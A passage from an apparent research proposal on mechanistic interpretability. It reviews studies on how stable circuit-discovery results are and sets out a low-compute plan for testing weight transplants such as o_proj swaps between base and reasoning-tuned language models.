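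Nobody can list every circuit in a full-size model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the test data 100 times for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and searched for the circuit each time. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits (connections in both, divided by connections in either). The average overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they generated new data or reworded the prompts instead.

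The search settings mattered even more. In one Llama task, two settings of the same search method gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.09, though they matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues note that some of the variation may come from limited data or from approximations in the method, so unstable results don't prove that there are several correct explanations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

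Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, and searched for separate circuits for rare and common tokens. In the largest model, circuits for different token frequencies had an average overlap of 0.37. Repeated searches at the same frequency gave 0.39, so the low overlap is little evidence of specialisation. Connections found for only one frequency also helped with the others, giving 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave for their own frequency. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

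They conclude that different circuits aren't enough evidence of different mechanisms. Their tests could have missed very small differences, and they didn't look at specialisation within a component. But the result is still a reason to read the grid cautiously. If o_proj ranks first in Qwen and third in Llama, the difference is informative only if the ranking varies less between seeds of the same model. For each pair, the researcher can also resample the test problems 100 times and report how often each module ranks first.

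### What to do first

The full plan takes a lot of compute, mostly for testing. For their 32B to 70B models, Shao and Wu needed about 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs to train a model and 2 hours to test it on one benchmark, or about 48 GPU-hours for training and 16 per test. Testing all 32 combinations on one benchmark would take 512 GPU-hours for each trained model, over ten times the compute used to train it. Gradient estimates like the one in Weight Patching can narrow down the candidates before the final tests with real edits.

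A small team can start with published models and train nothing. Shao and Wu ran their 1.5B to 14B models on a single A100. For the 1.5B pair, MATH-500 is a much better test than AIME because it has 500 problems and Hochlehnert and colleagues found a 33-point gap between the two models (51.7% against 84.9%). One run on 500 problems has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, so it could detect a transplant that recovers only a fifth of the gap.

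The first experiment could make 44 hybrids by transplanting 22 sets of weights in both directions: o_proj alone, q_proj alone, v_proj and o_proj together, and 19 random slices of 512 MLP neurons per block. The team should check its prompt and answer-reading program first, because the base model's MATH-500 score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs, more than randomness in its answers alone should cause.

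If some of the random slices do as well as o_proj, the claim fails for this pair, as does any claim about all such models, and the team can stop. If o_proj does better, the next step is to fine-tune the small model with only o_proj frozen, and to compare training only o_proj with training only q_proj. After that, the team can repeat the transplants in DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B. The grid is worth running only if o_proj beats its controls in both families.
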